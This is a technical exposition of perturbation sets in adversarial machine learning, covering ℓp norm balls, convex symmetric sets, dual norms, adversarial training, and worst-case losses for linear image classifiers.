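# Perturbation sets in adversarial learning: norm balls, convex symmetric sets, and how the norm changes robust error

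## Perturbations, threat models and robust error

A classifier is adversarially robust if it stays correct when somebody deliberately makes a small change to its input. Machine learning research on this property began with image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that networks which classify ordinary photographs accurately misclassify nearly identical copies of them, and it named those copies "adversarial examples". Both theory and experiments need a definition of "small", which researchers usually supply by fixing a set of allowed changes. This set is most often a ball, which contains every change whose length under some norm stays within a limit. Different norms give balls of very different shapes, so a classifier can withstand every change in one ball and fail on a change in another.

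The best-known picture in the field comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and changed each number encoding it by 0.007, which is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. They used the gradient of the network's loss to decide whether to move each number up or down, so that every change increased the loss. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one a gibbon. Random noise of the same size would usually leave the label unchanged, because its effects on the network's output tend to cancel.

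### From one picture to an error rate

An input is a vector x of d numbers. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072. Each input has a correct label y, and a classifier is a function f that assigns a label to every input. The simplest kind is the linear classifier for two labels, +1 and −1. It computes the score w·x + b from a weight vector w and an offset b, and outputs the sign of that score. Its decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted label changes, is a line in the plane and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

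If inputs and labels come from some probability distribution, the standard error of f is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh, unaltered input:

$$R_{\mathrm{std}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

Now let an adversary add a vector δ, the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The adversary must pick δ from εB. Here B is the perturbation set, which fixes the shape of what is allowed, and the budget ε ≥ 0 is a number that scales it. The pair (B, ε) is the threat model. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, define robust error in these terms:

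$$R_{B,\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{some }\delta\in\varepsilon B\text{ gives }f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

The word "some" makes this a worst-case measure. The adversary chooses δ after seeing x, y and the classifier, and one successful δ is enough for the point to count as an error. Because δ = 0 is always allowed, robust error is never smaller than standard error. The gap between them is the probability that f is right at x but wrong somewhere in x + εB. The definition also keeps y fixed as x changes, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

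This adversary acts only at test time. Corrupting the training data is a different problem, called poisoning, which has its own theory.

### The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls

For p ≥ 1 the ℓp norm measures the size of a perturbation as

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest |δᵢ|. The unit ℓp ball is the set of vectors of size at most 1. When B is that ball, εB contains exactly the perturbations with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

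In the plane, the ℓ1 unit ball is a square standing on one corner, with its corners on the axes at distance 1 from the origin. The ℓ2 unit ball is the disc of radius 1, and the ℓ∞ unit ball is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). The ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, and their boundaries all meet at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). A change to a single coordinate has the same size in all three norms, but a change spread over several coordinates has a different size in each. For example, the vector (0.7, 0.7) has ℓ1 norm 1.4, ℓ2 norm about 0.99 and ℓ∞ norm 0.7, so it lies outside the ℓ1 ball but inside the other two.

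The differences between the norms grow with dimension. If an adversary changes all d coordinates by t, the perturbation has an ℓ1 norm (total change) of d·t, an ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) of √d·t, and an ℓ∞ norm (largest change to any coordinate) of t. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 coordinates, so a perturbation of norm 1 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0003 under ℓ1, 0.018 under ℓ2, and 1 under ℓ∞.

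Changing the norm can change robust error even when the classifier, the data and ε stay the same. For example, the linear classifier in the plane with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 predicts +1 when the two coordinates have a positive sum. It gives the point (0.6, 0.6), whose label is +1, a score of 1.2. An ℓ1 adversary with budget ε = 1 can lower this score by at most 1, so the prediction stays +1. An ℓ2 adversary with the same budget can subtract (0.7, 0.7), which moves the point to (−0.1, −0.1) and flips the prediction. An ℓ∞ adversary can make the same move, since it changes each coordinate by only 0.7. The point therefore counts as an error under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1.

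### How ℓ2 and ℓ∞ became the usual choices

The ℓ2 norm was used first, as a quantity to minimise. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the δ with the smallest Euclidean length that would make the network give that label while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. They set no budget for the length of δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how Szegedy and colleagues made the search practical. They replaced the hard requirement on the label with a penalty, minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the network's loss for the wrong label, and searched for the constant c that gave the smallest successful change. They used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser that suits squared Euclidean length because that function is smooth. The procedure made AlexNet, another image network, classify a whole row of unrelated photographs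 as "ostrich".

Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for ℓ∞ on the precision of digital images, which often store each value in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every entry of δ is smaller than that in magnitude, the sensor or file format could not have recorded the difference, and a sensible classifier should not react to it. This condition is a bound on ‖δ‖∞, the largest magnitude of any entry of δ. They also considered a linear score whose d weights have average magnitude m. An adversary who moves every coordinate by ε, each in the harmful direction, shifts the score by εmd. The shift grows in proportion to d while ‖δ‖∞ stays at ε, so in high dimension many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

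Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, carries the same idea over to neural networks by treating the loss as roughly linear near x:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where L is the loss and θ stands for the network's parameters. It needs one gradient, where the L-BFGS search needed a long optimisation for every image. Cheapness probably did as much for ℓ∞ as the argument from precision did. The precision argument, in any case, supports the shape of the set much better than it supports the budgets people went on to use. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues themselves set ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above any rounding error. Their defence was a separate one: the digits are essentially black and white, and people can still read them after such a change.

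In 2016 Carlini and Wagner sorted attacks by whether they measured distance with ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ0, which counts altered coordinates and is not a norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They called the ℓ∞ ball a "natural notion" and left richer measures of visual similarity to future work. They also released their models and invited others to break them. Testing new ℓ∞ attacks on these models became common practice, which helped make ℓ∞ the standard norm.

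These budgets have since become conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that fixes ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both numbers come from earlier papers. The first lets every colour value move by eight of its 255 steps. The second lets one value move by half its range, or all 3072 values in an image by a little over two steps each. The benchmark's package page, maintained by Croce and colleagues, still heads its CIFAR-10 tables with these two budgets. An ordinarily trained network there has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% robust accuracy (one minus robust error) under either threat model. The best entries reach 73.71% robust accuracy for ℓ∞ and 84.97% for ℓ2.

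Those percentages are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for ℓp balls even when the network has a single layer, so the benchmark runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves an error, but a stronger attack might also succeed on some of the images counted as correct. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% under ℓ∞ for one model, while the package page lists 73.10% for the same model, apparently because the page uses the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

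Bunzel counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for ℓ∞ but only 20 for ℓ2. The leaderboard has no ℓ1 track, though work on ℓ1 continues. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates one CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ1 robustness and another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together.

### Neighbourhoods that vary with the input

The set εB offers the adversary the same menu of changes at every input. A more general formulation drops that restriction. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give the adversary a neighbourhood function N, which assigns to each x a non-empty set N(x) of inputs that may replace it. Robust error becomes

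$$R_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in N(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde x)\neq y\}\Big],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if f errs on x̃ and 0 otherwise. Setting N(x) = {x} removes the adversary and gives back standard error. If N₁(x) lies inside N₂(x) for every x, then N₂ describes a stronger adversary, and no classifier has a lower robust error against N₂ than against N₁.

The threat model (B, ε) is the case N(x) = x + εB. It is translation-invariant, meaning that moving x shifts the neighbourhood without changing its shape. Image experiments depart from this slightly because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An adversary can brighten a black pixel but cannot darken it, so the true neighbourhood is the part of x + εB inside the box [0, 1]^d. Theoretical work mostly ignores this constraint, which does not arise for data spread over all of ℝ^d, such as Gaussian data. Rotation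 departs further from translation invariance because the change it makes to each pixel depends on the image.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, a form they trace back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s:

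$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\varepsilon B}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The adversary solves the inner maximization by attacking a fixed network, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expectation equals the robust error. That loss has no useful gradient, so in practice L is a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy. The expectation over the distribution is also replaced by an average over the training set.

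Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the sign step at a smaller size and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever it leaves the allowed region. On CIFAR-10, they started from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8, took seven steps of size 2, and updated the network on the resulting image. As evidence that the approximation was good enough, they restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist, but gradient methods did not find one.

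The effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after one sign step, which cut its error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step examples and had no robustness against the repeated attack. Their own CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were unaltered, 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. A gap of this kind has persisted, with Bunzel's 98 ℓ∞ models averaging 7.6 points lower on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

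The min-max formula also applies to perturbation sets other than ℓ∞ balls. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) state the formula and prove their results for the ball of an arbitrary norm. In their analysis of Gaussian data, Bhagoji and colleagues require only that B be closed, convex, symmetric about the origin and extended in every direction.

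## Why perturbation sets are taken to be convex, closed and symmetric

Bhagoji and colleagues require the perturbation set B to be convex, closed and symmetric about the origin, which are almost exactly the conditions that make B the unit ball of a norm. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, closed if it contains its boundary, and symmetric about the origin if it contains −z whenever it contains z. A theorem that holds for every such set covers the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries, along with many that nobody has tested experimentally.

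### From a set to a norm

The gauge of B, also called the Minkowski functional, turns the set into a way of measuring vectors. It is the smallest factor λ for which the scaled copy λB contains x:

$$\|x\|_B=\inf\{\lambda>0 : x\in\lambda B\}.$$

If no λ works, the gauge is infinite. For the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 1, the vector (2, 2) has gauge 2, because the rectangle must be scaled by a factor of 2 to reach that point. For the ℓp unit ball, the gauge is the ℓp norm.

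A norm must give every vector a finite size and give size zero only to the zero vector. It must also satisfy ‖tx‖ = |t|‖x‖ and the triangle inequality ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖. The gauge scales correctly for positive t whatever B is, since λB contains x exactly when tλB contains tx, but the other requirements, including scaling for negative t, depend on B.

Convexity gives the triangle inequality. Suppose x = s·a and y = t·b, where a and b are in B and s and t are positive. Then

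$$x+y=(s+t)\Big(\tfrac{s}{s+t}\,a+\tfrac{t}{s+t}\,b\Big).$$

The vector in the large brackets lies on the segment from a to b, so it is in B by convexity. The gauge of x + y is therefore at most s + t, and letting s and t decrease to the gauges of x and y gives the inequality.

Symmetry gives $\|-x\|_B=\|x\|_B$, because λB contains −x exactly when it contains x. For $\|x\|_B$ to be finite for every x, B must be absorbing, meaning that every vector lies in some scaled copy of B. A convex set in ℝ^d is absorbing exactly when the origin lies in its interior. If B is bounded, it fits inside a Euclidean ball of some radius R. Every x in λB then has ‖x‖₂ ≤ λR, so $\|x\|_B\ge\|x\|_2/R$, and only the zero vector has size zero.

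Conversely, the unit ball of any norm on ℝ^d is closed, convex, symmetric, absorbing and bounded. Closedness makes the correspondence between sets and norms one to one. A disc has the same gauge with or without its boundary, but only the disc with its boundary equals the set of vectors of gauge at most 1. *Convex geometry of quantum resource quantification* (2017) states the general fact that closed convex sets containing the origin correspond one to one with closed convex gauges. For such a set B and any ε > 0, δ is in εB exactly when δ has gauge at most ε.

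Papers on adversarial robustness differ in which of the five conditions they list. Bhagoji and colleagues list all of them except boundedness, so they call the gauge a seminorm, which is a norm except that some non-zero vectors may have size zero. Dan and colleagues require only that the set be closed, convex and origin-symmetric, and call the gauge a norm. But a segment along the first axis can meet these conditions, and its gauge is not a norm because it is infinite for every vector off that axis. The difference matters only for unusual sets, since every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1 is bounded and absorbing.

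### The support function and the dual norm

A linear classifier reacts to a perturbation only through the number w·δ, the amount by which δ changes its score. The support function of a set S records the largest such change:

$$h_S(w)=\sup_{z\in S} w\cdot z.$$

For a symmetric convex B, this function is the dual norm, written $\|w\|_{B*}$. Scaling B by ε scales the supremum by ε, so an adversary with budget ε can move a linear score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$ in either direction. The definition also gives $w\cdot\delta\le\|w\|_{B*}\|\delta\|_B$ for every w and δ. In ℝ^d, the dual of the dual norm is the original norm.

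The dual of an ℓp norm is another ℓp norm. For 1 < p < ∞, let q be the exponent with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality bounds |w·z| by ‖w‖_q‖z‖ₚ. (It follows from Young's inequality, ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b, summed over the coordinates after scaling both vectors to size 1.) Every z in the unit ℓp ball therefore satisfies w·z ≤ ‖w‖_q. To see that some z reaches this bound for a non-zero w, take

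$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}}.$$

Since (q − 1)p = q, this vector has ℓp norm 1. Its inner product with w is Σ|wᵢ|^q / ‖w‖_q^(q−1) = ‖w‖_q, so the dual of ℓp is ℓq. The cases p = 1 and p = ∞ need no inequality. An ℓ1 adversary does best by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ|, and an ℓ∞ adversary does best by moving every coordinate as far as allowed in the direction of its weight's sign.

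An ellipsoid centred at the origin is the unit ball of the norm √(xᵀAx), where A is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Substituting u = A^(1/2)x turns the ellipsoid into the Euclidean ball and w·x into (A^(−1/2)w)·u. The largest value of w·x over the ellipsoid is therefore the Euclidean length of A^(−1/2)w, which is √(wᵀA⁻¹w). The adversary can move an input further along the ellipsoid's longer axes, so the components of w along those axes count more in the dual norm.

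| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Perturbation of size 1 that reaches it | Dual norm and perturbation for w = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | sign(wᵢ)·eᵢ, where wᵢ has the largest magnitude | 4, from (0, 1) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | w/‖w‖₂ | 5, from (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | sign(w) | 7, from (1, 1) |
| √(xᵀAx) | √(wᵀA⁻¹w) | A⁻¹w/√(wᵀA⁻¹w) | about 3.61, from about (0.83, 0.28), if A is diagonal with entries 1 and 4 |

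In the table, eᵢ is the vector with 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. The ℓ∞ row is the fast gradient sign method of the previous section with w in place of the gradient. The other rows give the one-step attacks for their norms.

The notation for the norm in the ellipsoid row differs between papers on Gaussian data. Bhagoji and colleagues write ‖y‖_Σ for √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, while Dan and colleagues write ‖x‖_Σ for √(xᵀΣx), which is the dual norm. Dan and colleagues partly warn of this difference in a footnote.

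### Why convexity is free for linear classifiers

Symmetry and closedness are easy to accept, but convexity looks like a strong restriction. An adversary who can make two particular changes need not be able to make a blend of them. Against a linear classifier, though, the blend would not help. The closed convex hull of a set S is the smallest closed convex set that contains S, and for every w

$$\sup_{z\in S} w\cdot z=\sup_{z\in\overline{\mathrm{conv}}(S)} w\cdot z.$$

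The right side is at least as large as the left because the hull contains S. For the other direction, let z = Σcₖsₖ, where each sₖ is in S and the non-negative weights cₖ sum to 1. Then w·z = Σcₖ(w·sₖ) is a weighted average of the values w·sₖ, so it cannot exceed the supremum over S. Every remaining point of the closed hull is a limit of such points z, and w·z is continuous in z, so the same bound holds there.

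If S is closed and bounded, some element of S attains the supremum of w·z, and a linear classifier has the same robust error against S as against its closed convex hull. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a case of this: an adversary who mixes perturbations from two different ℓp balls is no stronger against a linear model than one who picks a perturbation from either ball. The closed convex hull is also the largest set with the same support function h as S. It is the intersection of the half-spaces w·z ≤ h(w), so adding any point outside it would raise the supremum for some w.

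A simple example is S = {e₁, −e₁, e₂, −e₂} in the plane. An adversary with this set must change exactly one coordinate by exactly 1. The support function is the largest of w₁, −w₁, w₂ and −w₂, which is ‖w‖∞. The convex hull of S is the unit ℓ1 ball, whose dual norm is also ‖w‖∞. The same holds in d dimensions for the 2d vectors ±eᵢ. A linear classifier that withstands all 2d single-coordinate changes of size ε therefore withstands every way of spreading a total change of ε over the coordinates.

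The same construction is used outside adversarial learning. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), which concerns the recovery of simple signals from incomplete measurements, starts from a set of building blocks, called atoms, and uses the gauge of their convex hull, called the atomic norm. This gauge is the smallest total weight needed to build x from atoms. With the four atoms above, (0.5, −0.3) needs 0.5 of e₁ and 0.3 of −e₂, for a total of 0.8, which is its ℓ1 norm. *The Ordered Weighted $\ell_1$ Norm* (2014) points out that adding atoms inside the hull leaves the norm unchanged. The dual norm therefore stays the same if the adversary may also leave the input alone or change one coordinate by less than 1.

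For a nonlinear classifier, convexity is a substantive assumption, because replacing S by its convex hull can change whether the classifier is robust. Let the input be the origin, with label +1, and let f predict −1 inside a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5) and +1 everywhere else. None of the four perturbations in S reaches the disc, so f is robust to S at this point. The hull of S is the ℓ1 ball, which contains (0.5, 0.5), so f is not robust to the hull. A theorem about convex sets would therefore apply to a stronger adversary than the actual one.

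The difference can be large in high dimension. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, compared the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ ball with the largest one that fits inside the convex hull of that union. At d = 3072, the radius for the hull can be about 5.3 times the radius for the union. An affine classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on the larger ℓ2 ball, while for a general classifier, robustness on the union guarantees only the smaller one. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, fall between these two cases because they are affine on each of many separate regions. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) therefore offers the hull calculation as a "rule of thumb" for them.

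Convexity also rules out ℓp with p below 1. The formula (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p) is still defined, but its unit ball curves inwards between the axes. With p = 1/2, the vectors e₁ and e₂ both have size 1, while their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has size 2 and lies outside the ball. The triangle inequality also fails, since e₁ + e₂ has size 4 while the sizes of e₁ and e₂ add up to 2. For every p below 1, the unit ball contains the vectors ±eᵢ and lies inside the ℓ1 ball, so its convex hull is the ℓ1 ball and both balls have the support function ‖w‖∞. A result about ℓ1 perturbations of linear classifiers therefore covers these sets as well. The same hull argument will help with sparse attacks that limit both the number and the size of the altered coordinates.

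### Dropping the other conditions

If the perturbation set is not closed, a worst perturbation may not exist. In the open Euclidean ball ‖δ‖₂ < 1, w·δ gets arbitrarily close to ‖w‖₂ but never reaches it. The inner maximum in adversarial training is then a supremum that no perturbation attains. The practical effect is slight. For a linear classifier, robustness to the open and closed balls of radius ε differs only for inputs exactly ε from the decision boundary, and Gaussian data with non-degenerate covariance fall there with probability zero.

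Closedness matters more in proofs that some best classifier exists. Bhagoji and colleagues prove such a result for general neighbourhoods N(x), which they require to be non-empty, closed and suitably continuous in x. They need to determine whether two inputs from different classes are adversarially indistinguishable, meaning that the adversary could turn both into the same input. Two disjoint closed balls have a gap between them, so they stay disjoint if their centres move slightly. Open balls can be disjoint without a gap, and then an arbitrarily small movement can make them overlap. Closedness therefore gives the cost function in their transport problem the semicontinuity that the proof requires.

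Symmetry makes the attack equally strong against both labels. The adversary can lower the score of an example with y = +1 by up to ε times h_B(−w), and raise the score of an example with y = −1 by up to ε times h_B(w). These amounts are equal for every w exactly when the closed convex hull of B is symmetric. If B is the set of vectors whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, for example, the adversary can only brighten pixels. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 1, it can raise the score by 7, as much as the full ℓ∞ attack can, but cannot lower it, so the attack only affects the class labelled −1.

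Symmetry also ensures that the adversary can leave the input unchanged, because a non-empty convex set that contains both z and −z contains their midpoint, the origin. Bhagoji and colleagues note in their appendix that if B lacks the origin, the dual construction can produce negative values and can no longer be interpreted as a norm. For example, the support function of B = {e₁} is w₁, which is negative whenever the forced move lowers the score. Dan and colleagues also use symmetry in their lower bound on robust error, where the adversary must be able to shift the Gaussian for one class by δ and the Gaussian for the other by −δ. If the adversary cannot make both shifts, the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes may need an offset even when the classes are equally common.

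If B is unbounded, the adversary can move inputs arbitrarily far in some directions. For example, the strip |δ₁| ≤ 1 in the plane puts no limit on δ₂, so e₂ has gauge 0 and the dual norm of w is infinite unless w₂ = 0. A linear classifier with any weight on the second coordinate has robust error 1 for every positive ε, because the adversary can push any input across the decision boundary. Only linear classifiers that ignore that coordinate can do better. This is a sensible model of a feature that an attacker fully controls, such as a field that a user fills in, and the seminorms of Bhagoji and colleagues allow for it.

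If B is not absorbing, the dual norm is zero for some non-zero w. Suppose the adversary can alter only the first coordinate, by at most 1. Then B is a segment, e₂ has infinite gauge, and the support function is |w₁|. This is zero for any classifier that relies on the second coordinate alone, so the adversary cannot affect such a classifier at any budget. Requiring B to be bounded keeps the dual norm finite, and requiring it to be absorbing also keeps the dual norm positive for every non-zero w.

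### Beyond ℓp balls

Ellipsoids are the simplest addition to the ℓp family, and Davenport and Romberg list them beside norm balls among the standard convex sets in their lecture notes. An ellipsoid is symmetric only if it is centred at the origin. Under the ℓ2 norm, a change of 1 in a person's age is as large as a change of 1 in their income, but an ellipsoid can give each feature its own scale. If the ellipsoid is the set of perturbations δ with δᵀAδ ≤ 1, and A is diagonal with entries 1/sᵢ², then a perturbation confined to coordinate i can be as large as sᵢ.

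Group norms treat several coordinates as one unit. Split the coordinates into non-overlapping groups g, let δ_g be the part of δ in group g, and add up the Euclidean lengths:

$$\|\delta\|=\sum_g\|\delta_g\|_2,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_g\|w_g\|_2.$$

In a CIFAR-10 image, for instance, the three colour values of each pixel could form a group, which gives 1024 groups of three. Traonmilin and Gribonval (2015), in *Stable recovery of low-dimensional cones in Hilbert spaces*, describe the atoms of this norm as vectors of length 1 that are non-zero in only one group. They also state that the dual of an atomic norm is a supremum over the atoms alone. The dual norm of w is therefore the largest ‖w_g‖₂ over all groups g. An adversary who perturbs only group g can achieve ‖w_g‖₂, and spreading the perturbation over several groups achieves no more than perturbing the best single group. The norm is ℓ1 if each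 coordinate is its own group, and ℓ2 if all coordinates are in one group. Their list of atomic norms also includes the nuclear norm of a matrix (the sum of its singular values), whose atoms are matrices of rank one.

Adding two perturbation sets can also give a set in this class. If the adversary may add one perturbation from B₁ and another from B₂, the set of possible sums is convex and symmetric, and its dual norm is the sum of the dual norms for B₁ and B₂. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε₁ and a separate ℓ2 budget of ε₂ can therefore move a linear score with weights w by up to ε₁‖w‖₁ + ε₂‖w‖₂.

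If a single perturbation must satisfy both limits, B is the intersection of the two balls. Its gauge is the larger of the two gauges, and for two norm balls its dual norm comes from the cheapest way of splitting w between their duals:

$$\|w\|_{(B_1\cap B_2)*}=\min_{u+v=w}\big(\|u\|_{B_1*}+\|v\|_{B_2*}\big).$$

Suppose an adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1 and the whole input by at most k in total, where k is a whole number from 1 to d. The best attack changes the k coordinates with the largest |wᵢ| by 1 each, so the dual norm is the sum of the k largest values of |wᵢ|. This is an ordered weighted ℓ1 norm, which is a weighted sum of the magnitudes, sorted from largest to smallest, with non-increasing weights. At k = 1 it is the ℓ∞ norm, the dual for an ℓ1 adversary, and at k = d it is the ℓ1 norm, the dual for an ℓ∞ adversary.

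## The dual norm in the worst-case loss of a linear model

For a linear model, the worst loss an adversary can cause has a closed formula that depends on the perturbation set B only through the dual norm of the weights. Training and testing the model against an adversary therefore require no search over perturbations.

### The robust margin

Take a linear classifier with weights w and no offset, and an input x with label y = ±1. The product y(w·x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. After a perturbation δ it becomes

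$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x+w\cdot(y\delta).$$

The adversary controls only the second term. Because B is symmetric, yδ ranges over all of εB as δ does. The largest value of w·z for z in εB is $\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$, by the definition of the dual norm, and by symmetry the smallest is the negative of that. Hence

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_B\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}.$$

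This quantity is the robust margin. With an offset b, the first term becomes y(w·x + b) and the second stays the same. The adversary reduces every example's margin by the same amount. Apart from ties at zero, the classifier's robust error is the probability that the robust margin is negative.

Training usually minimises a loss φ that depends on the margin m, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). Neither function ever increases with m, so the perturbation that minimises the margin also maximises the loss:

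$$\max_{\|\delta\|_B\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\varphi\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}\big).$$

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses both identities for ℓp attacks. It credits the second to *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018), which studied ℓ∞ attacks. The argument requires φ to be non-increasing, but φ does not have to be convex. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) assumes convexity instead. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so the adversary only has to compare shifting the score by $+\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$ and by $-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$. This version also covers losses that fall and then rise, such as squared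 error.

The min-max problem of adversarial training thus becomes a minimisation over w alone. If φ is convex and non-increasing, this minimisation is convex, because the robust margin is a linear function of w minus a norm.

The same formula gives the distance from x to the decision boundary w·x = 0. A perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −w·x, and |w·δ| is at most $\|w\|_{B*}\|\delta\|_B$. So δ has size at least

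$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_{B*}},$$

and the worst perturbation of exactly this size does reach it. For ℓ2 this is the school formula for the distance from a point to a plane. Doubling w doubles the robust margin but leaves the distance unchanged.

### The worst perturbation for each norm

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, show that the worst perturbation for the hinge and logistic losses under any norm is δ = −εyv. Here v is a subgradient of the dual norm at w, meaning a vector of size 1 in the norm of B with $w\cdot v=\|w\|_{B*}$. For an ℓp attack with 1 < p < ∞, v is the vector from the previous section that attains Hölder's bound, and its entries have sizes proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1). As p grows, this exponent falls towards 0 and the attack approaches the ℓ∞ attack, which moves the coordinates by equal amounts.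 The exponent grows without limit as p falls towards 1, so the perturbation concentrates on the coordinate with the largest weight, as in the ℓ1 attack. If several weights tie for largest, an ℓ1 adversary can split the budget between their coordinates in any way.

Suppose w = (3, −4), x = (2, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.3. The score is 6 − 4 = 2, so the unperturbed hinge loss is 0.

| Attack | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | Robust margin | Distance to boundary | Worst hinge loss |
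|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (−0.18, 0.24) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ3 | about 5.58 | about (−0.22, 0.25) | about 0.32 | about 0.36 | about 0.68 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (−0.3, 0.3) | −0.1 | about 0.29 | 1.1 |

Only the ℓ∞ adversary changes the prediction. It moves x to (1.7, 1.3), where the score is 5.1 − 5.2 = −0.1.

In high dimension the effect can be drastic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of unaltered images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. The attack is exact for this model, so the amount ε‖w‖₁ exceeded the margin of nearly every image that the model had classified correctly. (Their printed formula for the adversarial loss multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which gives the wrong sign for the class labelled −1.)

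### Squared loss

In regression, y is a real number and the loss is (y − w·x)². The adversary can shift the prediction w·x by any amount between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$ and $+\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$. The best attack pushes it further from y in whichever direction it already errs, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_B\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}\big)^2.$$

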